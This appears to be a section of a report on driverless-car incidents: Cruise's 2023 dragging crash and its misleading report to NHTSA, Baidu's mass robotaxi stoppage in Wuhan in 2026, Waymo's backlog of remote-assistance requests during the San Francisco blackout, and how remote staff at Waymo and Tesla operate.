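More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October. That day the company briefed several agencies, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions. The employee playing it had a poor internet connection at home, the video froze or went black in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise told journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and kept repeating this after its leaders knew it was false.

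That afternoon, NHTSA received the full video it had requested. The written crash report that Cruise filed the same day did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and neither did its ten-day update. NHTSA found the omission by watching the video, and in September 2024 it announced a $1.5 million penalty. The rules required companies to describe what happened after a crash as well as during it, but NHTSA needed independent evidence to check whether Cruise had done so.

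The two official accounts of Cruise's motives differ. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It paid $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.

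### The recall and the end of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, saying that the company had failed to disclose the pullover. Cruise paused its entire driverless fleet two days later, and in early November it recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA that with the new version, the car would have stayed stopped on 2 October instead of pulling over.

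According to Anchorage Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalls all its driverless cars after pedestrian hit and dragged* (2023), the update was meant to improve how cars chose between staying put and moving out of traffic after a collision, depending on the incident. It did not make them stay put every time, so Cruise kept its rule and tried to correct the inputs.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated, from past driving data and simulations, that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven only a little over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such crash in five million miles is about 39 percent if they happen once every 10 million miles on average, and about 5 percent if they happen once every 100 million. The crash therefore fits the pessimistic end of Cruise's range better, though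 one crash is not enough to establish the true rate.

It is not known how the new software would have performed in driverless service. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take (GM, 2024). By then Cruise had resumed only limited activity with human drivers, according to Engadget's *Cruise lays off half its staff after GM sunsets robotaxi program*. Cruise laid off half its staff, including the chief executive and the chief safety officer, and some of the remaining staff moved to work on GM's driver assistance system.

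NHTSA closed its investigation the next month. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and notes that the cars had tried to avoid all five. The agency closed the case because the recall was meant to address the defect and no version of Cruise's system was still on public roads. GM has not entirely given up on robotaxis, and its chief product officer expects its self-driving personal cars to move into that market eventually, according to Popa (2026), in *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*.

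### Should a car move after a collision?

Koopman mainly recommends that a driverless car stay still after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. It should also wait briefly for remote assistance. He considers aiming for a "minimal risk condition" inadequate in complex situations, because the maneuver can do more harm than staying stopped. He also recommends that remote staff alert the emergency services whenever they suspect an injury, and says a safety supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging.

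He also suspects that public criticism influenced Cruise's design. In August 2023, a line of stopped Cruise taxis clogged streets in the North Beach district, and the company had reason to want its cars out of the way quickly. Neither report explains why Cruise chose the rule, so this is conjecture.

Koopman accepts that getting out of travel lanes quickly is desirable. Suppose another car sideswipes a robotaxi in the middle lane of a motorway at night, causing minor damage and no injuries. If the robotaxi always stays put, its passengers are left in the worst place in the ranking, with traffic approaching at full speed. If the radio link is also down, it is unclear how long they would wait for a remote assistant.

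With the invented numbers from the previous section, staying in a dangerous lane for half an hour leads to 0.005 expected injury crashes, compared with 0.00015 for moving to the shoulder and waiting there. Moving prevents 0.00485 expected injury crashes, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the car would injure someone trapped underneath is below about 1 in 200. Waiting one minute in the lane for a remote assistant to look adds 0.01 ÷ 60, or about 0.00017, expected injury crashes. If the assistant reliably spots a trapped person within that minute, the wait is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is trapped is above about 1 in 6,000.

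That chance is probably much lower after a sideswipe between two cars on a motorway than after a collision with an unidentified object beside a crosswalk. Waiting in the lane is also less dangerous on a city street. Koopman's advice is therefore strongest on streets like the one where the Cruise crash happened, and weakest on fast roads with no pedestrians.

One possible rule would require a car to stay stopped after any contact with an object that might be a person, whichever side the impact seems to be on, until someone has checked. Under this rule, the Cruise car's errors about the side impact and the lane edge would not have mattered, because its software treated the unidentified object as a possible pedestrian. But the software put every small object in that category, so a car that clipped a traffic cone or a trash can would also stop in its lane and wait for someone to check.

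## The Baidu fleet stoppage in Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan stopped in traffic and stayed there, although at least one later proved able to drive out of the way. The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Wuhan is Apollo Go's largest site in China, with more than 1,000 driverless cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

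### The evening of 31 March

Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, and sent officers out with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Witnesses cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) said some cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Early the next morning, police blamed a suspected "system failure" and said that all the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt.

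*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how Lu Guanggu's car halted on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His trip, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service didn't answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded.

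Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone picked up, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Why Did 100 Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze?*, from the industry newsletter Ride AI, reports hotline waits of up to an hour and a half. One agent told callers that investigating required a specific vehicle number, and denied knowing of any wider outage. The hotline seems to have had a procedure for a single broken car but not for an outage affecting a hundred.

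Accounts of collisions differ. Ride AI counted at least three on social media in which drivers had run into stopped taxis, and Wang mentions videos of rear-end crashes. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that the authorities divided liability between the parties in one case, which involved the driver of a Tank 300 SUV. The Spanish news agency EFE reported no accidents in Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). The videos make that hard to believe, but no source reports an injury.

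The lack of injuries is weak evidence that the stops were safe. The section on safe stops uses an invented risk of one injury crash for every 100 hours that a car stands in a dangerous lane. At that rate, if 100 cars each stood in such a lane for two hours, which is probably too long for most of them, we would expect two injury crashes, but there would still be about a one in seven chance that nobody got hurt.

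### What is known about the cause

The police called their finding preliminary, and by 23 July neither the government nor Baidu had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

The popular explanation is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers. Apollo Go's customer service staff blamed "network abnormalities", as EVMagz reported. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's publication that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the event, states as fact, without giving a source, that the lost link triggered the cars' "minimal risk strategy", the Chinese term for the emergency maneuver, which made them stop on the spot.

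The theory fits the voice message in Lu's car, the dead SOS buttons, and the fact that his car moved off once the SOS system responded, which suggests that its steering and motor still worked. But a faulty software update or a mistaken command from a server could also stop many cars at once. The theory alone does not explain why only about a tenth of the Wuhan fleet seems to have stopped. The outage may have been partial, or many of the other cars may have been off the road that evening.

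### Common-cause failure

A single cause almost certainly stopped all of the cars. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several things that the designers had counted as separate. A backup is useful only if it still works after the fault that disables the main system.

Suppose a car has two radio links, and each is down for one hour in every 1,000. If they fail independently, both are down for one hour in a million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each link's downtime comes from something they share, such as a server that both connect to. That shared fault takes out both links for 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of the time, or one hour in 20,000. The car is then cut off for about 50 times as long as a designer who assumed independent failures would calculate, and a third link to the same server would barely help.

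Something similar may have happened in Wuhan on a larger scale. Duplicate steering motors, brake circuits and computers would not have helped if each car needed an answer from one cloud service before it moved. If the lost-link theory is right, remote assistants also could not have helped the cars get moving again, because they reach the cars over the same connection.

The stoppage bears on the second premise of the safety argument, that a vehicle still has enough working parts to reach a stopping place. If the lost-link theory is right, the Wuhan cars stopped in the road even though nothing on the usual list of parts that need backups had failed. If a car needs the network to reach the roadside, the network belongs on that list, and every car in the fleet shares it.

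Baidu said that its cars had covered more than 190 million kilometers without a safety driver on board, as Singh reports. That distance is good evidence about failures that affect one car at a time, but it reveals little about cloud outages, which affect the whole fleet at once. The frequency of outages has to be estimated from the number of months the cloud service has run, regardless of the fleet's size.

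### One stopped car and a hundred

A company can plan for cars that fail one at a time. At the invented rate of one stop per 1,000 driving hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars has about one stop an hour, which a few crews can handle. This example assumes ten crews, each needing half an hour per car, including the drive there. A car standing in the lane again has a risk of 0.01 injury crashes per hour.

| | One car | 100 cars on separate occasions | 100 cars at once |
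|---|---|---|---|
| Average time until cleared | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 2.75 hours |
| Time until the last car is cleared | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 5 hours |
| Total hours standing in a lane | 0.5 | 50 | 275 |
| Expected injury crashes | 0.005 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

The same hundred stops cause five and a half times as much harm when they happen together, only because cars have to wait for a crew. The table understates the harm of simultaneous stops, because crews have to drive through the traffic jams that the stopped cars cause. Police who have to help passengers out of the cars, as they did in Wuhan, are also unavailable elsewhere in the city.

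A fault that stops many cars at once may also be fixed for all of them at once. ChinaEVHome reported that the affected cars were working normally again by the next morning, and if restoring one server releases every car, nobody has to visit them one by one. The length of the outage is therefore the most important number, and Baidu hasn't published it. The passengers' wait also depended on where they were. Someone in a car stopped on a city street can usually get out and walk to the sidewalk, but on an elevated ring road there may be nowhere to walk to.

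### Stopping on the spot or reaching the roadside

A big advantage of stopping in place when the link fails is simplicity. The car needs little more than working brakes and doesn't have to change lanes. Its behavior is predictable, and engineers can test the maneuver thoroughly. A company that doesn't trust its cars without remote backup may well prefer this design, and a regulator may too. German law requires a stop when the radio link fails.

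The design gives up all control over where the car stops. It therefore depends on a quick rescue, which a network failure makes unlikely. In the hypothetical example from the section on safe stops, a two-hour wait in the lane is about 67 times as harmful as one on the shoulder.

Even if moving without remote backup made the trip to the shoulder ten times riskier than in the example, staying in the lane for two hours would still be about 17 times riskier than the trip. The comparison changes only if the car cannot sense its surroundings properly or cannot steer, and a lost radio link causes neither problem.

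Zhu also thought the cars should ideally have pulled over. To do so without a network, a car has to carry its own map and choose a stopping place with its own computers. Where an elevated road has no shoulder, it may have to drive for several minutes to the next exit with nobody able to help. A Level 4 vehicle should be able to do this. On Smith's stricter reading of the definition, a car that can reach the roadside only after someone answers its call isn't Level 4, because neither the road nor a broken part was stopping it.

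There is also no obvious reason for every car to stop the moment the link fails. A working car could finish its trip, let its passenger out and park. Cars could also stop at different times so they don't all need the same stretch of shoulder.

### The pause on new permits

Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the Chinese authorities suspended new permits for Level 4 vehicles in late April. Companies could not add driverless cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities. According to Infobae, three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), met officials from the cities concerned and demanded a full safety review. The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors, although their cars had not stopped in Wuhan. The regulators may have feared a weakness common to the industry, but they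 didn't publish their reasoning.

The review ended in late June, and the authorities gradually began issuing permits again in July, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu had suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April, and by 3 August people could again book its cars in three of the city's districts. In October, the car maker Xpeng received a license to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). The pause is over in practice, but the fault that caused it has not been publicly explained.

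### The mandatory standard

On 30 July 2026, China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It covers passenger and goods vehicles and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, according to the ministry's announcement in 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026).

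At Level 3, the emergency maneuver begins when the person in the car doesn't take over, or under certain other conditions. The system must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside stop unsafe. It must switch on the hazard lights and let the person intervene, and nobody can reactivate the system until the vehicle has been restarted. At Level 4, the vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

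The preference for stopping at the roadside predates the Wuhan stoppage. The ministry's February draft already called for Level 3 cars to move somewhere they wouldn't hinder traffic, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

The rules for remote staff matter more here. EVMagz reported that an earlier draft allowed remote assistance at Level 4, for example from a robotaxi control center. *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), an April analysis by the law firm Sidley, found that the proposal limited remote staff's role in the driving itself. The June version, which was submitted for approval, required a Level 4 system to manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the driving, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The 100-day commentary adds that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails,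 the car's own system must choose a reasonable response rather than leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode notes that the final text also covers remote assistance.

If the final text keeps the June wording and the lost-link theory is right, the standard would forbid what happened in Wuhan, because the cars would have had to get themselves to the roadside. If the driving software was at fault, this is less clear, because a manufacturer could call the failure severe and rely on the exception for stopping in the lane. The rule's effect therefore depends on who decides which failures are severe.

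That decision will come up during the compliance check, which has three layers, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*: a review of the company's safety capabilities, an audit of its safety file, and independent tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. Testers can easily switch off one car's radio link on a track and watch where it stops. Testing what happens when a thousand cars lose the same server is much harder, so evidence about that would have to come from the safety file, which the manufacturer writes. A Baidu subsidiary helped draft the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026).

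A vehicle standard also doesn't determine how many people are available to rescue stranded passengers. Shanghai's local rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, go further. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), they require a company to send staff to an immobilized driverless vehicle within 15 minutes and to have one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with special approval. At the lower ratio, a hundred cars stopping at once would have at least 34 remote officers. But if the network is down, those officers can't connect to the cars, and the company would need enough field staff to send someone to all hundred within 15 minutes.

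## The San Francisco blackout, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis could still send requests to remote staff, but the staff could not answer them all quickly enough. Baidu's cars in Wuhan, by contrast, may have lost their connection to the company's servers.

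### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

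The times below come mainly from Waymo (2026) and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote with its police, fire and emergency departments. Both are filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in driverless cars. The start and peak of the outage come from Smart Cities Dive (2025).

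| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals fail |
| 1:09 p.m. | The utility begins to experience a significant outage |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic, and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks; Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; 911 dispatchers begin calling its emergency hotline |
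| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the blacked-out area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

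Waymo's robotaxis made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the blackout, almost two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, but all the stops together add up to at least 53 hours.

Waymo at first refused to publish the number. At the California Public Utilities Commission's 9 January hearing, transcribed in *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer called even the total a trade secret because it could reveal how heavily the company uses its fleet. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but not how long each stop lasted or where it happened.

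### Effects on emergency services

The city presented its evidence at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. The most serious case was the ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. City staff first called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 p.m. to have the car moved, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a crew would come. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient.

At 5:32 p.m., firefighters set out for a burning building, and the city messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another crew. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

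Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The hotline had already failed once, in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response and the mayor had to send a text message.

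The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, once for 41 minutes. The count is probably too low, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. The increase also reflects the blackout itself, which would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis. The individual cases are therefore better evidence than the totals. They also fit poorly with the lawyer's statement on 9 January that Waymo's cars had stopped in front of emergency vehicles only a few times and briefly, though Waymo was still reviewing its logs at the time.

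Half of the safety argument's fourth premise held. The cars waiting for confirmation had reported their own stops, so Waymo could know about them within seconds, but it did not resolve them promptly. The hotline, the other way to get a car moved, failed at the same time. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed both the confirmations and the hotline.

The third premise, that stopping is less risky than going on, depended on the fourth. Waiting at a dark intersection for a second opinion is cautious if it takes a few seconds, but a ten-minute wait blocks the road.

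### How a cheap check became a bottleneck

A confirmation takes perhaps half a minute of one person's time and may prevent a crash. But every car relies on the same group of people, and during a blackout many cars need confirmations at once.

An example shows how quickly this can go wrong. It uses 70 agents, the number KQED reported Waymo had for about 3,000 cars nationwide. The other numbers are invented, though 1,000 cars is close to the size of Waymo's San Francisco fleet at the time.

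If each agent needs 30 seconds per request, 70 agents can clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request every ten minutes, 100 arrive per minute and the agents keep up. If the cars each send one every five minutes, 200 arrive per minute and the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait a little over four minutes (600 ÷ 140).

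This calculation ignores the fact that waiting cars do not send new requests, which would slow the queue's growth. If each car sends its next request only after another five minutes of driving, the queue stops growing once about 300 cars are waiting. However, an agent probably needs longer than assumed to judge a dark intersection full of stopped cars, which would make the queue grow faster. The table accounts for both effects.

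| Driving time between requests | Time to answer one | Time a car stands per request | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 48 |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 2.1 minutes | 300 |
| 5 minutes | 60 seconds | 9.3 minutes | 650 |

Doubling the rate of requests raises the number of standing cars about sixfold. Then doubling the time each answer takes more than quadruples the wait. The fleet can seem well staffed until shortly before it gets stuck. The table assumes evenly spaced requests and agents who serve no other city, so a real queue would start to build sooner.

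According to Waymo's lawyer, the company introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, deliberately erring toward asking for confirmation, and they had worked in smaller outages. That experience was misleading, because in a small outage most of the fleet is outside the affected area and sends few requests. The fleet had also grown, and Waymo conceded that it needed to match the checks to its current scale.

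### Explanations for the backlog

On the weekend of the blackout, several experts suspected that the cars had lost cellular service. Smith considered this too, and in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* he also suggested that the cars may have rejected what the assistants proposed, or that Waymo may have managed its queue badly. Waymo later said that the requests arrived but the answers came late, which counts against lost service as the main cause. This account leaves open whether Waymo had too few people, used them poorly, or both.

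Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. One resident told Fortune that he saw five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment. If five cars stand in a line and each has sent a request, answering the first car's request can start to free the whole line. If an agent answers the fifth car first, it still can't move, and it may need to ask again because the situation may have changed by the time the road ahead is clear. A system that treats each car as independent would not give the first car priority, and Smith doubts that the industry's systems for sorting requests are good enough.

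Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because the company could not help so many cars at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, drew a similar conclusion in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). She wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

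Operations and software are less separate than Koopman's phrase suggests. Waymo's engineers decided that a car needing help should wait where it was, so a shortage of staff led to blocked streets. If the cars had pulled over to wait, the same backlog would still have delayed passengers but obstructed far fewer people. Under Smith's stricter reading of Level 4, a car that waits for help in an active lane where a human driver would not stop is arguably Level 3.

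### When to suspend a fleet

Koopman argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems, but when the problems started is disputed. Waymo says it had no notable trouble with dark signals until about 5 p.m. The city's records show a car blocking the street at the substation at 2:20 p.m. and hotline calls from about 3 p.m. The blocked street is weak evidence by itself, because a single car can get in the way of firefighters on any day. Repeated calls from dispatchers during a spreading blackout were a much better warning.

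Even by Waymo's timeline, 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. The incidents involving the ambulance and the blocked fire crew both happened in that period. Stopping new rides at 5 p.m. might not have cleared the ambulance's route by 5:28, since cars would still have had to finish their trips and find somewhere to park. A suspension at 3 or 4 p.m. would probably have helped much more.

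Suspending service late is also less effective, because cars returning to the depot still have to cross dark intersections and may send a request at each one. Most of the city's incident reports came after 5:55. Some may describe cars that had stopped earlier, but the reports still show that ending the ride service did not quickly clear the streets.

The queue example suggests monitoring the number of requests rather than the waiting time. In the first row of the table, the agents are already busy about two-thirds of the time, yet cars hardly wait. An operator that reacts only to long waits will act only after the queue has started to grow. Waymo has since installed an alert based on the number of requests, which detects sudden increases in requests about dead signals.

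A company that suspended service at every local power cut would often strand riders unnecessarily. The blackout also disrupted the subway and light rail, so some people needed a car more than usual. The resident who saw the five Waymo cars was on his way to the airport and took an Uber because his train station was closed. In this case, though, the argument for caution was strong, because the city was advising people to stay home.

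Koopman's main worry was an earthquake, since companies cannot suspend service before one. Thousands of cars might then need help at once, perhaps without a phone network. They would have to leave the road without anyone's permission. The city wants regulators to require plans for quickly moving the cars off routes that ambulances and evacuees need.

### Changes since the blackout

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars there send fewer requests. According to KQED, Waymo also changed how its operations team responds to power cuts and improved staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it added. SFCTA lists more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency.

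Sending fewer requests addresses the cause of the backlog, but it removes a human check from intersections where the software used to request one. The 7,000 crossings do not show how safe this is, because they may include crossings that a remote assistant had confirmed. The change also applies only to dark signals, and a flood or a crowd could still cause a surge of other requests.

At the hearing, Waymo apologized but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has per car. It would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. Both sides agreed that the company relies too much on firefighters and police to move its cars. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

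The city asked the California Public Utilities Commission to require emergency plans that expand as fleets grow, joint exercises, and data on every stoppage. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had proposed simulated emergencies two months before the blackout. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's current rulemaking. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, covers permits, airports and the disclosure of operating areas. It does not adopt the city's disaster-planning requests, but the proceeding remains open. A separate state law that sets a time limit for answering the hotline took effect in July 2026.

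Later disruptions went only partly better. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars jammed streets around the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show. Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported that some ran out of battery and that other stalled robotaxis blocked the tow trucks sent to fetch them. This disruption began with crowds rather than dark traffic signals, but the cars again obstructed the people who were supposed to move them. KQED (2026) also reported that Mayor Lurie asked the state to require companies to prove they can handle large events before deployment, and that a bill in Congress would improve coordination between the companies and emergency workers.

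Waymo put fewer cars on the road on 18 November because heavy rain was forecast. When the rain flooded streets, several cars got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026) before the company suspended service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Five days later, before more storms arrived, it stopped all service in the city from 4 a.m. (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). The mayor welcomed the decision. The company had set no end date for the pause.

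## What remote staff at Waymo and Tesla do

Waymo described its remote agents' work in detail two months after they fell behind during the San Francisco blackout. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts had sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office summarized the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

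Six of the companies replied that their staff advise vehicles and do not drive them. Aurora (2026), for example, wrote that nobody can remotely steer, brake or accelerate its trucks. Tesla replied that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort.

### One request at Waymo

Waymo's agents wait in a pool, rather than watching particular cars, until a car's automated driving system (ADS) sends a request. The ADS may do this even when it could confidently proceed alone, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. Software then matches the request with a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean or whether anyone is still inside. Others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle.

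Waymo gives an example in which an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, then rejoined the road at the agent's suggestion.

The ADS drives the car throughout. A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and Waymo's American centers, and 250 milliseconds to or from its centers abroad. The average time from request to answer, including the agent's time to look and respond, is "a matter of seconds". In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves its question before an answer arrives. At the dark traffic signals of December 2025, however, the cars waited for an agent.

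All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The cyclist example supports this for one kind of bad advice, because the car's sensors could detect that the suggested path was about to be blocked. But a car that asks for help because it can't interpret a scene has much less information to check the answer against. According to Markey's office, federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

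The senator's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, since a school bus usually keeps its stop sign out for much longer than a quarter of a second. A misjudgment by the agent is at least as plausible, and a faster connection would not prevent it.

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that giving a car even one necessary input can be enough to make someone its driver. He suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it waits for help. At Level 2, a person must constantly supervise the driving and be ready to intervene. Waymo's agents fit this role poorly because they see the scene only briefly and have no brake pedal. But his argument raises the question of who is responsible when a car follows an agent's wrong answer.

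### Waymo's agents

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time and puts the fleet at 3,000 cars in February. The total number of employees must be larger, because keeping 70 seats filled around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week (70 × 168 ÷ 40 = 294).

Waymo therefore had one agent on duty for about every 43 cars. By October, it had around 4,000 vehicles, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. If it still had 70 agents on duty, there would be one for about every 57 cars.

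About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. If one center fails, software reassigns its work to another. The agents in the Philippines work for contractors under Waymo's supervision and need a Philippine driver's license and fairly good English. All agents need a clean driving record and must pass drug, color vision and spatial recognition tests.

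New agents attend lectures, watch experienced colleagues, practice on replays of real events and then handle live requests under supervision. They must pass a test for each type of request, and Waymo's software blocks the tools for any type they haven't passed. They recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certification at once and must retrain before returning to live work.

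Markey's office objects that a Philippine driver's license does not show knowledge of American traffic law. Waymo replies that it teaches its overseas agents the local U.S. rules. The best evidence would be the error rates of overseas and U.S. agents on the same kinds of requests. Waymo measures whether its agents' answers are correct, but its letter gives no figures.

Waymo has a separate Event Response Team, made up of its most experienced agents, that handles complex incidents and works only in the United States. After a crash, team members speak to the police and passengers, arrange towing, and gather the photos, police reports and sensor logs that Waymo needs for its reports to regulators.

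Waymo aims to alert its staff to a collision within about 100 milliseconds, but its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision even if no one has confirmed it. Koopman recommended the opposite after the Cruise crash, and Waymo's letter does not explain how a car would determine that it is safe to move.

The team also has a tool for a car stuck partly in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles per hour, with the steering held at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

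### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff work in Austin, Texas, and in Palo Alto, California, where they provide backup for the Austin service. Like Waymo's agents, they answer requests from a queue, and they can connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. Passengers can also request help and speak to them.

According to Tesla's letter to Markey, remote staff can advise the car, change its path or destination, restart its systems, lock or unlock its doors, or nudge it a short distance forward or backward. If everything else fails, they may drive it directly. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the software then limits them to 10 miles per hour. Before accepting any commands, the software checks the quality of the connection and the health of the car's systems.

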